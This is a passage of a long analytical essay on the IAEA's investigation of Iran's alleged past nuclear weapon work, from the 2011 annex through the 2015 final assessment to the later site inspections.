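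They thought professional scientists were unlikely to make such a mistake, and concluded that the graph was either careless work or an amateurish hoax. But a government with its own experts should also have been able to forge a correct graph, so the error does little to show which it was. Jeffrey Lewis, who believed that Iran had a covert weapon programme until 2003, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012) that he would expect real documents of this kind to exist, but he was not convinced that this was one of them.

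The evidence connecting the graph with the annex is also weak. The same news reports cited a senior diplomat, "considered neutral", who said the graph was one of the diagrams the Agency had referred to. However, the annex does not mention diagrams, only models and the results of calculations, and the Agency did not confirm the connection. According to the diplomat, investigators had received the graph in 2011 and soon noticed the flaw. If the graph was part of the evidence for the annex, the Agency should have told readers about the flaw, or at least said that it had doubts about some of the material.

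### The question of planted designs

In February 2015 a criminal case in the United States raised a different possibility, that an intelligence service might plant false evidence in Iran. A jury had just convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, of disclosing secret information. The Department of Justice described the operation he had worked on as an effort to undermine Iran's nuclear weapons programme. *IAEA May Review Intelligence on Iran Case*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Financial Tribune, says trial documents showed that the CIA had passed doctored blueprints for nuclear weapon components to Iran in February 2000. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA sting against Iran's nuclear program could prompt IAEA reassessment* adds that the blueprints went to Iran's representatives to the Agency in Austria.

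Two unnamed Western diplomats told Bloomberg that the Agency would probably review the intelligence it had received about Iran. Jenkins, quoted by Common Dreams, said hostile agencies might plant a "smoking gun" for inspectors to find. Dan Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama School of Law, saw the case as a warning about relying on evidence from states opposed to Iran.

The trial papers do not show that this happened. The CIA gave Iran the flawed designs to mislead its scientists, and nothing published from the trial connects the designs with any claim in the annex. The designs also could not explain calculations that Iranians supposedly carried out in 2008 and 2009, unless somebody had used them as a starting point. The 2015 final assessment does not mention the CIA designs or any review of the evidence prompted by them.

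Planted designs would still be a harder problem than forged documents. When a foreign government gives the Agency a forgery, inspectors can at least ask about the gap in its provenance. If they found a planted blueprint in an Iranian office, they would know where they had found it and might wrongly conclude that Iranians had drawn it. To avoid this mistake, they would need evidence of what Iranian engineers had done with the blueprint, such as the engineers' own calculations or test results.

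### The Agency's findings in 2015

In its final assessment, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The annex's main claim had covered only 2008 and 2009. The IAEA called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented" and noted that some of the explosives modelling also had conventional military uses. Member States had supplied more information since 2011, including a report of a 2009 project on how certain materials behave under pressure.

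Iran denied that it had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device. It told the Agency that the published papers on neutron calculations came from one person's work, and in April 2015 it showed Agency staff that person's doctoral thesis. It declined to discuss its modelling of explosives because that work had a strong conventional military aspect.

Agency staff had found similarities between the published Iranian papers and the studies that Member States had supplied, including matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions. These similarities are the most specific evidence the Agency described for the modelling claim. They would be natural if the same people had written both, since scientists often reuse their own wording and figures. A forger could also have copied from the papers to make false studies look Iranian. The dates might help to decide between these explanations, because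 a study written before a paper existed could not have been copied from it. The Agency did not say whether it had received any of the matching studies before the papers appeared.

If the finding is right, it weakens the American judgement that Iran had not restarted weapon work by mid-2007, because the US definition of a weapons programme included design. But the Agency also found that the activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort. A few scientists making incomplete calculations would fit both this and the American view that the organised programme had stopped.

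The result on the neutron source was much less clear. The Agency wrote that, even before the Road-map, it had already judged one indicator that Iran had manufactured such sources to be "weaker than previously considered". It did not identify the indicator or explain what had changed. Since the wording refers to manufacture, the Agency may have meant the small capsules that one Member State had reported. The four-year programme was about validating a design, so the downgrade did not necessarily apply to the claim about that programme.

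Iran told the Agency in September 2015 that it had done no practical or theoretical work on neutron sources driven by shock waves. It confirmed that researchers at one institution had used other equipment to produce short neutron pulses, and it showed Agency staff the institution's neutron research facilities on 9 October. The visit could confirm that Iran did ordinary neutron research, but could not rule out work on shock-driven sources. The Agency did not say whether it accepted Iran's denial, and it left the neutron source out of its overall assessment, so it neither confirmed nor withdrew the claim about the four-year programme.

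## The 2015 final assessment and the closing of the file

The Road-map required the Agency to complete a procedure by a fixed date without having to answer every question, so the Agency could leave the claim about the neutron source unsettled. It issued its final assessment on 2 December 2015, and the Board closed the file on 15 December.

### Five months for twelve areas

Earlier attempts had gone slowly. According to the IAEA, ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 failed to produce even an agreed way of working. A framework in November 2013 led to eighteen practical steps. Only three concerned possible weapon work, and Iran had completed one of those three by July 2015.

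Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, signed the Road-map on 14 July 2015. The work then went as follows:

- On 15 August, Iran handed over its written explanations and related documents.
- On 8 September, a week before its deadline, the Agency sent Iran its questions. For each area it listed the indicators from the 2011 annex, reviewed what it had learned since, and asked for clarification.
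- Between 15 September and 14 October, experts from the two sides met in Iran on seven days. Agency staff also visited particular locations on five days, the last of them 15 October.
- On 24 November, the two sides held a final technical meeting in Vienna.
- On 2 December, Amano issued the final assessment.
- On 15 December, the Board adopted its resolution.

That left about five weeks between the Agency's questions and the last expert meeting, although most of the events in question had happened at least twelve years earlier. The Road-map said only that the activities would be "aimed at resolving" the outstanding issues, so Iran could meet its obligations by supplying explanations and attending meetings, even if the Agency found the explanations unconvincing. The Agency's report that all the activities had taken place on schedule did not mean that Iran had answered the questions.

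### The nuclear deal and the deadline

On the day Amano and Salehi signed the Road-map, Iran concluded a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Tabatabai (2015) described the Agency's report as one of the boxes to tick before that relief could begin. Emily Landau and Ephraim Asculai, in INSS's *The IAEA Investigation into Iran's Nuclear Past*, point out that the deal required only a report, not one that said the Agency was satisfied. (INSS is an Israeli research institute.)

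In October, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would not carry out some of its obligations until the Board had closed the investigation, according to Davenport's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work* (2016). The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated the warning on 29 November, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*. The six powers also wanted the deal to go ahead. TASS's *Iran, P5+1 agree draft IAEA resolution closing Iran’s nuclear dossier* reports that, according to a Russian diplomat, they and Iran had agreed on a draft of the closing resolution before the Board met.

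Politics therefore set the deadline and largely settled the Board's decision in advance. It is less clear whether politics also shaped the findings. MEMRI, which translates and analyses Middle Eastern media, quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as threatening to stop the deal if the report or the Board fell short of "the stipulated commitments". MEMRI infers that Iran was constantly pressing Amano for wording that would satisfy it completely. Kelley calls the report "more of a political document than a technical one" and suspects that it was written partly to deflect criticism of the 2011 annex. Tasnim News Agency's *IAEA Chief Hails “Significant Progress” on Iran’s Nuclear Issue* reports Amano as saying that the Agency had kept to its technical mandate, "not straying into politics".

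The report's content is good evidence that Iran did not control the wording. The Agency rejected Iran's account of the building at Parchin, concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device, and found a coordinated effort that Iran denied. But the deadline limited what the Agency could learn. In the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA’s Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Heinonen praised the Agency's work under the time limit but noted that Iran had not let it interview key personnel. The Agency could hardly have held out for those interviews without delaying the deal.

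### What the wording means

Most of the allegations in the final assessment begin with some version of "information available to the Agency indicated". The phrase describes what the evidence would show if true, without committing the Agency to believing it. The Agency gives its own judgement where it writes "the Agency assesses".

In four areas of its 2015 assessment, the IAEA wrote that it "has not received additional information" since 2011, or none apart from the workshop visits. The IAEA was not ruling on the allegation when it wrote this. Nor did it mean that nobody had told it anything, because it used the phrase about procurement after describing Iran's answers on that subject.

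The most ambiguous wording is the Agency's statement that it had "no credible indications" of weapon work after 2009. This could mean that it had no information about such work, or that it had some but did not find it credible. Heinonen wrote that in "IAEA-speak" the phrase could well mean that the Agency had further information that had not passed its vetting. He added that Iran might simply have become better at keeping secrets.

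The Agency did not say how confident it was in its judgements. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2015) attributed this to the Agency's limited access to information. But limited access is a reason to state low confidence rather than omit a confidence rating. The 2007 US estimate gave such ratings despite gaps in the intelligence.

In its final assessment, the Agency repeated its 2011 finding in the past tense, writing that it "found" the information to be, overall, credible. It added that information received since then had contributed to the analysis, but it did not give a new verdict on the evidence as a whole or rule on whether the alleged studies documents were authentic. The 2011 annex had at least called the missile papers unlikely to be forgeries. The final assessment leaves that judgement out but does not withdraw it, so the Agency may only have been shortening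 the text.

The 2015 assessment still did not name any supplier of intelligence, and it made the suppliers harder to tell apart. In the annex to its 2011 report, the IAEA (2011) had attributed the information about the 2003 explosives experiment to one Member State. In 2015 it attributed the same allegation to "Member States". The plural might reflect further support for the allegation, or it might refer only to the two states that had reported later work on a smaller version. The Agency also dropped its remark that it had directly examined one state's information on recovering uranium from fluoride compounds.

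### The outcomes in the twelve areas

The Agency's findings varied greatly from one area to the next.

| Area | Type of outcome | The Agency's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Management structure | Against Iran | A structure suitable for coordinating the work existed before the end of 2003 |
| Procurement | No judgement | No additional information |
| Nuclear material | Mostly in Iran's favour | No indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late |
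| Components for a device | Partly in Iran's favour | No activities directly traceable to the supply network's designs |
| Detonators | Purpose left open | Relevant to a nuclear device, with growing ordinary uses |
| Explosive initiation | Purpose left open | Relevant to a nuclear device, with a few other uses |
| Hydrodynamic experiments | Against Iran's account | Evidence did not support Iran's explanation of the Parchin building |
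| Modelling | Against Iran | Iran modelled a nuclear device, incompletely |
| Neutron source | No judgement | One indicator weaker than before |
| Test preparations | No judgement | No additional information |
| Missile payload | No judgement on the studies | Two workshops verified |
| Fuzing and firing | No judgement | No additional information |

In five of the twelve areas, then, the Agency did not say whether it believed the allegation.

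### Management and procurement

Under the Road-map, Iran confirmed a significant proportion of the Agency's information about the organisations named in the annex. It denied that there had been a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive device, or that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had been parts of one. The Agency judged that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure "suitable for the coordination" of activities relevant to developing such a device.

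In its overall assessment, the Agency wrote that Iran had carried out the activities "as a coordinated effort". This is a stronger claim than saying that Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapon work, since such a structure might not have been used that way. The Agency did not explain what evidence justified the stronger claim. The alleged studies documents are an obvious candidate because they include correspondence between the projects, but Iran calls them forged.

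The Agency's account of the years after 2003 changed more. According to the annex, Member States had reported that Fakhrizadeh went on to lead a new section of the Ministry of Defence with at least seven research centres. The final assessment doesn't mention that section of the ministry, and says that the later activities "were not part of a coordinated effort". The two accounts are compatible if the centres mainly did conventional work. The annex described them that way, though it added that some of the work had possible nuclear applications. But the Agency should have said whether it now doubted the earlier information.

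The procurement allegations concerned equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as high-speed switches, high-speed cameras and radiation detectors. On 16 September 2015 Iran confirmed that it had enquired about a particular high-speed camera, but said the camera was for a conventional purpose and had not been bought. Iran again denied that a named company had tried to acquire high-speed switches.

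Iran's confirmation shows that the Agency's information about the camera enquiry was accurate, but it does not show what the camera was for. The Agency did not judge the camera's purpose and left procurement out of its overall assessment. The annex had described procurement attempts "throughout the entire timeline", which ran to 2011, but in the final assessment the Agency said it had no information about any after 2007.

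### The 19.8 kilograms of uranium

The Agency considered whether Iran had a secret source of uranium and whether the AMAD Plan had any uranium to work with. On the first question, it found that the Gchine mine could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006. It also judged the green salt process flawed.

The second question arose because Member States had told the Agency that kilogram quantities of natural uranium metal were available to the AMAD Plan, although nobody had used them. In August 2011 inspectors measured uranium metal and waste from old conversion experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. They found 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared, a shortfall of about 7%.

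The US ambassador to the Agency, Glyn Davies, linked the shortfall to the reports of metal in the military programme and suggested that it might be "another piece in the puzzle". Butt (2014), in *The Case of the “Missing” 19.8 kg of Iranian Uranium*, quotes these remarks and argues that no uranium was ever missing. The material had been under Agency seal since 2003. Butt explains that uranium in drums of mixed waste is very hard to measure, so a new estimate was likely to differ from the old one. He adds that the shortfall was only 0.2% of the 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium that the Agency treats as a significant quantity. Kelley makes the same points, but also writes that the Agency failed to mention the seal in 2011. A footnote to the 2011 report does mention it, as Butt acknowledges.

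The difficulty of measuring waste is Butt's best argument. The seal is weaker evidence than he thinks, because it rules out removal only after 2003, by which time the AMAD Plan had allegedly stopped. If someone had taken metal earlier and Iran had overstated what was left in the drums, inspectors would later have found the same kind of shortfall. The comparison with 10,000 kilograms doesn't answer the suspicion either. The concern was that the metal might be useful in weapon-related tests, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN may lower estimate of missing Iran uranium* explained in 2012, and nobody thought that 20 kilograms of natural uranium could make a bomb.

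In February 2012 the Agency reported that the discrepancy "remains to be clarified" and said it had asked for access to records and to staff who had worked on the experiments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. It re-evaluated the figures in 2014. In its final assessment, the Agency referred to a possible discrepancy of "several kilogrammes" and said this was within the uncertainties of measurement and accounting.

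This removed the shortfall as evidence against Iran, but it did not disprove the claim about the AMAD Plan. Suppose, as an invented example, that the measurement of the material could be wrong by 8%:

270.7 × 0.08 ≈ 21.7 kilograms

A difference of 19.8 kilograms would then be unremarkable, but inspectors would also be unable to tell if someone had removed 5 kilograms. The Agency allowed for this when it concluded that any nuclear material the AMAD Plan "may have" had would have been too little to stand out from these uncertainties.

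Butt was right that the Agency should have explained the matter sooner. Diplomats had repeatedly cited the discrepancy in public, and one told Reuters in 2012 that it was likely to be "buried".

### Components, test preparations and fuzing

The allegation about bomb components began with the fifteen pages on uranium metal that Iran had received from the Khan network. In 2007 a member of the network told the Agency that Iran had also received design information for a nuclear explosive. The Agency worried that this design might be more advanced than the one the network had sold to Libya.

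In 2015 the Agency found no indications of activities that it could trace directly to the fifteen pages or to the network's designs. This finding is about whether Iran used the information, not whether Iran had it. It also doesn't cover a Member State's separate claim that Iran had done preparatory work, without nuclear material, on making uranium components. Iran told the Agency that it had done no metalworking specifically designed for nuclear devices, and would not discuss similar work for other purposes. A state may have good military reasons to refuse, but the refusal left the Agency unable to check Iran's distinction between the two kinds of work.

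The final assessment says that the Agency "identified" the fifteen pages during discussions in 2005. Kelley objects to this wording because it sounds as though inspectors had caught Iran hiding the pages. He says Iran handed them over voluntarily.

On preparations for a nuclear test, the Agency repeated the claims about long-distance firing trials and the paper on test arrangements. It now dated the alleged preparations to 2002 and 2003, which the annex had not done. It left out the second Member State's opinion that the arrangements matched those of real nuclear tests, and said only that the paper had been "identified" as relevant to a nuclear test.

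The fuzing documents concern the missile's firing system, which also had to keep the payload safe until it reached the target. The final assessment summarises these documents again without adding anything new. It doesn't repeat the 2011 conclusion that analysts could rule out every other payload with an airburst option, or Iran's admission that the information, if true, would amount to a weapon programme. As with the remark about forgery, the Agency did not say whether it still held the 2011 conclusion.

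### The verdict beside the 2011 summary

The main report of November 2011 had summarised the allegations in a few lines, which can be set against the conclusions of 2015:

- In 2011 the information indicated efforts to procure nuclear-related and dual-use equipment, "some successful". In 2015 the Agency gave no judgement on them.
- In 2011 it indicated efforts to develop undeclared ways of producing nuclear material. In 2015 the Agency found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond the activities Iran had declared late.
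- In 2011 it indicated that Iran had acquired weapon information from the Khan network. In 2015 the Agency found no work that it could trace directly to that information.
- In 2011 it indicated work on an Iranian weapon design, including tests of components. In 2015 the Agency judged that the work had gone no further than "feasibility and scientific studies" and gaining some useful skills and capabilities.
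- In 2011 it indicated a "structured programme" before the end of 2003. In 2015 the Agency assessed that there had been "a coordinated effort" in the same period.
- In 2011 it indicated that some activities might still be going on. In 2015 the Agency assessed that some had taken place after 2003, and had no credible indications of any after 2009.

The Agency had become firmer on the central charge, because it now stated as its own judgement what it had earlier attributed to "the information". But it claimed less about how far Iran had got. The phrase about feasibility studies is also vague, so we can't tell from the verdict whether the Agency believed that the large explosives experiment alleged for 2003 took place. Such an experiment sounds like more than a study, but the Agency might have counted it among the "capabilities".

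Some summaries went beyond the Agency's words. Davenport's article opens by saying the IAEA had reported that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme before 2003. The Agency instead described its finding as "activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device". The difference matters because such activities can take place without anyone having decided to build a bomb.

The Agency had limited new evidence for its firmer judgement. In an interview with The Real News Network, Kelley said the report contained almost nothing new. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *IAEA Report Reveals Iran Obeys Letter of Deal, Not Spirit* found that the conclusions seemed to come almost entirely from Member States' intelligence. That is largely true of the conclusions about modelling, but too strong for those about detonators and multipoint initiation, which Iran had acknowledged.

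In the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*, Amano conceded that the Agency could not reconstruct every detail, but said that his report gave "clear answers" on whether Iran had carried out relevant activities and whether it was still doing so. The first answer was clearly yes, but the second was less clear because the lack of credible indications of work after 2009 did not establish that it had stopped.

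### What the Board closed

The Board adopted its resolution by consensus. In the text, which appears in the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), the Board "notes" the final assessment without endorsing or rejecting it. It also notes that the activities in the Road-map took place on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board did not find that Iran had broken its obligations or that Iran had answered the allegations.

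The Board also decided that twelve earlier resolutions on Iran would end once the Agency verified that Iran had taken the first steps under the nuclear deal. The Board would keep the deal on its agenda for up to ten years, and Amano would continue reporting for as long as Iran's commitments under it lasted. Henry Ensher, the US representative, told the Board that the resolution did not prevent the Agency from pursuing new information, particularly about weapon work, according to USIP's *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work* (2015).

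At the meeting, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. South Africa's governor supported his statement and called it a historic day for the Board (Seokolo (2015), in *International Relations on Iran's Nuclear Programme*).

### Iran's reading

Iran set out its view in a note of 7 January 2016, which the Agency circulated as INFCIRC/893 (IAEA, *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente*, 2016). Iran quotes about a dozen findings that it says agree with its own statements, and it rejects the conclusions about a coordinated effort and an organisational structure. If the Agency meant research on technologies with several uses, Iran says, that research was always for civilian or conventional military purposes, and the NPT does not forbid it. Iran treats the flaws in the green salt process as a sign that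 the alleged studies documents are forged. It also cites "Operation Merlin", in which the CIA passed doctored designs to Iran, as a coordinated effort to falsify documents against it.

Some of Iran's quotations from the Agency are misleading. Iran quotes the Agency as saying that the 2003 experiment did not take place in the region of Marivan, but cuts the words that place it at "a location called 'Marivan'". It also quotes the finding that there was no chamber at Parchin in September 2015, but leaves out that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building.

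Iran's broadest argument is that its programme must always have been peaceful because the Agency found no credible indications that it had diverted nuclear material. That finding doesn't show the programme was always peaceful, because most of the alleged work needed no nuclear material.

Iranian politicians interpreted the outcome differently from one another. President Hassan Rouhani said the Agency and the Board had admitted that Iran never left its peaceful path. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, said that the Agency now claimed Iran "did some research" on nuclear weapons, and that all its members had a right to such research. Larijani's version is closer to what the Agency wrote, although the Agency did not say that members had this right.

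### Kelley and the critics of the closure

The headline of Kelley's article calls most of the Agency's claims "groundless", but in the text he argues more cautiously that the Agency had been unable to justify its accusations in four years. He says the article is not a defence of Iran and that the 2011 concerns remain partly unresolved, but he thinks it reasonable to close the file.

Kelley mainly objects that the Agency never explained how it judged the reliability of what Member States told it. The Agency had exposed forged documents in earlier cases, but he finds no sign that it used this experience on the Iranian material. He also notes that the annex mentioned simulated bomb components made of tungsten, while the final assessment refers only to "high density materials". He considers tungsten a poor substitute for uranium in such experiments and suspects that the Agency was quietly covering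 a mistake. The change is suspicious, but it isn't a retraction, because the broader wording still includes tungsten.

Another of his objections is weaker. He argues that the Agency misled readers by describing a visit to a university's neutron research facilities under the heading of bomb initiators. But Iran itself had included general neutron research in its written answers about initiators, so the Agency had a reason to report the visit under that heading.

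Other critics thought the Agency had been too lenient or the Board too hasty. According to The Algemeiner's *Think Tank* (2015), Albright's institute wrote that the investigation "cannot be understood to be concluded". The institute also argued, according to The Tower, that denials and untruthful answers should not count as cooperation. Landau and Asculai wrote that the Agency had in effect found Iran guilty and the Board had then let Iran "off the hook". They thought the Agency had done its best, and blamed the six powers for separating the nuclear deal from the investigation.

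Kelley and these critics agree that Iran left important questions unanswered. Kelley thinks a state can't be expected to disprove anonymous accusations, while the institute treats the lack of answers as evasion.

Heinonen wanted fuller answers because inspectors who know what a state did in the past, and who did it, have a baseline for noticing if the work starts again. Other experts at the Belfer Center thought the Board should now concentrate on carrying out the deal and using the inspection rights it provided. But Landau and Asculai warned that once sanctions were gone, nobody would have the leverage to make Iran cooperate with a new investigation. The Agency began one in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

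## What the seized archive and later inspections showed

The Agency closed its investigation in December 2015 without access to Iran's own archives on the alleged weapon work. In early 2018, Israeli agents took what Israel describes as part of such an archive from a warehouse in Tehran. From 2019, inspectors visited and sampled places that the seized material apparently pointed to. This allowed them to check some of the claims against physical evidence.

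### The archive and who examined it

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced the seizure on 30 April 2018. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents took some 55,000 pages of documents and another 55,000 files on CDs, including photographs and videos. Israeli officials estimated that this was about a fifth of the whole archive. By comparison, the alleged studies documents had run to just over a thousand pages.

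Arnold, Bunn and their co-authors visited Tel Aviv for Harvard's Belfer Center in January 2019 at the Israeli government's invitation. They examined samples of the archive and received briefings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that two of them acknowledged the limits of the visit. The Israelis were confident that they had taken a representative sample, because many of the documents gave an overview of the entire programme. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the files left behind, and agents looking for evidence of weapon work would have been more likely to take incriminating files than files on conventional explosives.

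In a later journal version, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2021) reported that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and test one underground. They also reported that the programme had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood, and that Iran had help from a number of foreign scientists and access to several foreign weapon designs. *The Iranian Nuclear Archive* (2019), a memo by David Albright's institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly describes a "substantial, rapidly advancing" weapons effort in the early 2000s.

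In their *Commentary*, Moniz and Sherwood-Randall (2019) called the Belfer study a valuable fact check on the claims made when Israel revealed the archive. A visit like this can show whether the documents support what Netanyahu said about them, but it is a poor way to detect a forgery, because the visitors saw only samples and Israel both supplied and held them.

### What the archive changes

If the archive is genuine, it supports the central allegation of 2011 and goes beyond it. The Agency wrote in the 2011 annex that Iran "may have planned" preparations for a nuclear test, and in 2015 it gave no judgement on this. According to the Belfer scholars, senior officials had decided to hold such a test. The Agency's 2015 phrase about "feasibility and scientific studies" would then have understated both Iran's intentions and its progress.

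The drawing and photographs that Israel released from the archive also support the allegations about the missile payload and the chamber at Parchin. The archive adds to the evidence that Iran had foreign weapon designs. Iran could have had the designs without using them, so the 2015 finding that no Iranian work could be traced directly to the Khan network's designs may still be right.

The published findings offer much less support for the claims about later years, such as the computer modelling of 2008 and 2009 or the neutron source programme that allegedly began in about 2006. Albright and his colleagues believe that weapon work continued after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form. Their most specific example is the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which they say Iran began under the AMAD Plan to make weapon-grade uranium and continued in secret after the plan ended. That would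 be an important addition to the 2011 account, but it concerns producing material, not the design work that the annex dated to the later years.

Iran rejects the Israeli material. In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the Agency circulated in June, Iran's mission in Vienna described the Agency's case as resting on "fabricated data provided by the Zionist regime". It argued that information from a state that attacks Iran and assassinates its scientists can't be a sound basis for an impartial assessment.

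Israel's hostility to Iran is a reason to check the archive, but it isn't evidence that the archive is false. Porter's earlier accusation that Israel forged the alleged studies documents raises a bigger problem. If he was right, Israel could have made the archive match them, so agreement between the two collections can't establish that either is genuine. A better test is whether the archive led inspectors to something that nobody outside Iran could easily have arranged.

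### Turquzabad and Varamin

The Agency's new inquiry had a different legal basis from the old one. Iran had objected in 2011 that detonators and warhead drawings were outside the safeguards agreement. From 2019 the Agency asked mainly about uranium that Iran might have failed to declare, which is the central subject of that agreement.

The IAEA concentrated on four places. As usual, its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) does not name who supplied the information. Iran says Israel did. Albright and colleagues write that the Agency has the entire archive, and that the archive discusses roughly 15 other major AMAD sites.

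The first site inspectors visited was Turquzabad, a district of Tehran where Iran had allegedly stored nuclear material and equipment in a warehouse. The Agency learned of the allegation in September 2018. Satellite pictures showed containers leaving that summer, and people scraping and landscaping the ground from early November. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors.

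Iran described Turquzabad as an ordinary industrial area with warehouses for goods such as detergents, food and scrap metal. It said a tenant had altered the ground at the landlord's request before handing the property back, which might explain the landscaping but not the uranium.

In August 2019 the Agency asked Iran about Varamin and gave it supporting documents and photographs. Iran did not answer, and in January 2020 it refused a request for access. It let inspectors in in August 2020, after Grossi, the Agency's new Director General, reached an agreement with Tehran. The inspectors found processed uranium there too.

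The Agency concluded that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant between 1999 and 2003. It had milled uranium ore and converted it into uranium oxide, and possibly, on a laboratory scale, into green salt and the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate until 2004. The Agency replied that neither the samples nor satellite pictures from 1999 to 2004 supported this. The IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dropped the word "possibly" from its description of the laboratory work.

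This conflicts with the 2015 final assessment, which found no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late. If the Agency is right about Varamin, Iran had a secret conversion plant, which weakens its objection that the military had no reason to want a second conversion process. But this doesn't show that the one-page green salt flowsheet came from Varamin or that an Iranian drew it.

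### The missing uranium and the metal disc

The Agency also returned to the shortfall of uranium at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, which in 2015 it had attributed to measurement uncertainty. In March 2022, while Iran was dissolving the waste and metal at Esfahan, the Agency verified the 302.7 kilograms of uranium that Iran had declared. Inspectors can measure a solution much more accurately than a drum of mixed solids.

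The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003–2004. In May 2024 the Agency told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the amount missing from the old metal production experiments, and later that year it raised its estimate of that amount. Iran rejects the calculation and again points to the Agency's seal, which dates only from 2003.

The experiments may be connected with Lavisan-Shian, the cleared site where the Physics Research Centre had been. The Agency assessed that in 2003 people there drilled at least one disc of natural uranium metal to make flakes, which they then processed chemically. Ten such discs, weighing about 10 kilograms in total, had been available. In 2022 the Agency couldn't say where the disc was and said Iran might have melted it and returned it to declared stock.

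In January 2022 the Agency told Iran that the issue was "no longer outstanding at that stage", although it had not accepted Iran's account. It later explained that further efforts would not be useful because Iran had provided too little information, the site had been levelled and too much time had passed.

### Why a sample differs from a document

Inspectors know where they took a sample, who wiped the surface, who sealed the bag and which laboratories received it, and the laboratories can test the particles again. When a government supplies a document, the Agency has to rely on that government for most of the record of where the document came from and who handled it.

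Sampling can also show that the state that suggested the location was wrong. If the archive's description of Varamin had been false, inspectors would probably have found no processed uranium there. Checking one document against another from the same supplier provides no comparable test.

Sampled particles also can't show who processed the uranium, why, or, usually, when it reached the site. The Agency noted that some particles from Turquzabad resembled earlier ones from imported centrifuge parts, and that the work at Varamin couldn't explain all the kinds found at Turquzabad. The enriched particles therefore don't prove that there was a secret enrichment plant.

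Iran argues that a saboteur contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad. It offered this explanation without evidence in 2022, and said in 2025 that its security services had found further clues. The possibility matters because a state willing to forge an archive might also plant uranium. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives the archive's account of Varamin even odds. If the account is true, inspectors have an 80% chance of finding processed uranium. If it is false and nobody interfered, the chance is 5%. A positive sample then raises the probability that the account is true to about 94%:

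0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

But suppose that a forger would have had a 30% chance of successfully contaminating the site. Under a false account, the chance of a positive sample becomes

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.335

and the probability that the account is true falls to about 70%. A sample is therefore strong evidence only if planting is unlikely. A saboteur would have needed access to at least two sites and the right kinds of uranium. The satellite pictures from 1999 to 2004 also make sabotage a less convincing explanation for Varamin. They don't support the account of the site that Iran gave in 2022, and nobody planting uranium there later could have changed them.

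### The Marivan claim after 2015

The annex's claim about Marivan was hard to confirm, and the Agency later corrected it. The annex placed a 2003 experiment in the region of Marivan. In 2015 the Agency said instead that the experiment took place at a location "called" Marivan, and in 2022 it reported that this location was near Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the town of Marivan. The site had two neighbouring areas, one for outdoor explosives tests and one with support buildings.

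In July 2019, immediately after the Agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, satellite images showed demolition at the support area. Iran said a ministry had sold the area to a private buyer, who knocked down the buildings to recover metal. Inspectors visited the site in August 2020 and found processed uranium particles. After the visit, two bunkers at the test area disappeared. Iran said unknown people had looted them and that it had then demolished what was left.

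Iran told the IAEA that the bunkers had mainly sheltered a bomb disposal unit. In 2025 it added that the explosions there had been controlled ones to dispose of old or faulty munitions. Iran therefore acknowledges that explosions took place near Abadeh but denies that they had anything to do with a nuclear weapon. It also called the IAEA's photographs of the bunkers "fabricated". The IAEA answered that the photographs matched satellite images and what inspectors had seen at the site. This match confirms what the bunkers looked like, but not what equipment had once been inside or around them.

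According to the Associated Press, Iran said in 2023 that another country had operated a mine at Marivan under the Shah, and that the depleted uranium particles there could have come from the miners' instruments and equipment. The Agency called this "a possible explanation" and no longer considered the matter outstanding. The *U.S. Statement* (2023) to the Board objected that Iran had provided no evidence for the explanation.

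Even if Iran was right about the particles, the Agency's main claim about Marivan could still be true. An explosives experiment that uses no uranium leaves none behind, so the particles can't show whether the experiment took place, whatever their origin. In February 2025 the Agency repeated its assessment that Iran had planned to use nuclear material there.

According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency assessed in its comprehensive report of May 2025 that Iran carried out several explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It also assessed that Iran was planning a "cold test", in which engineers detonate an assembled device whose core can't produce a nuclear explosion. The Agency had no information on whether Iran carried one out.

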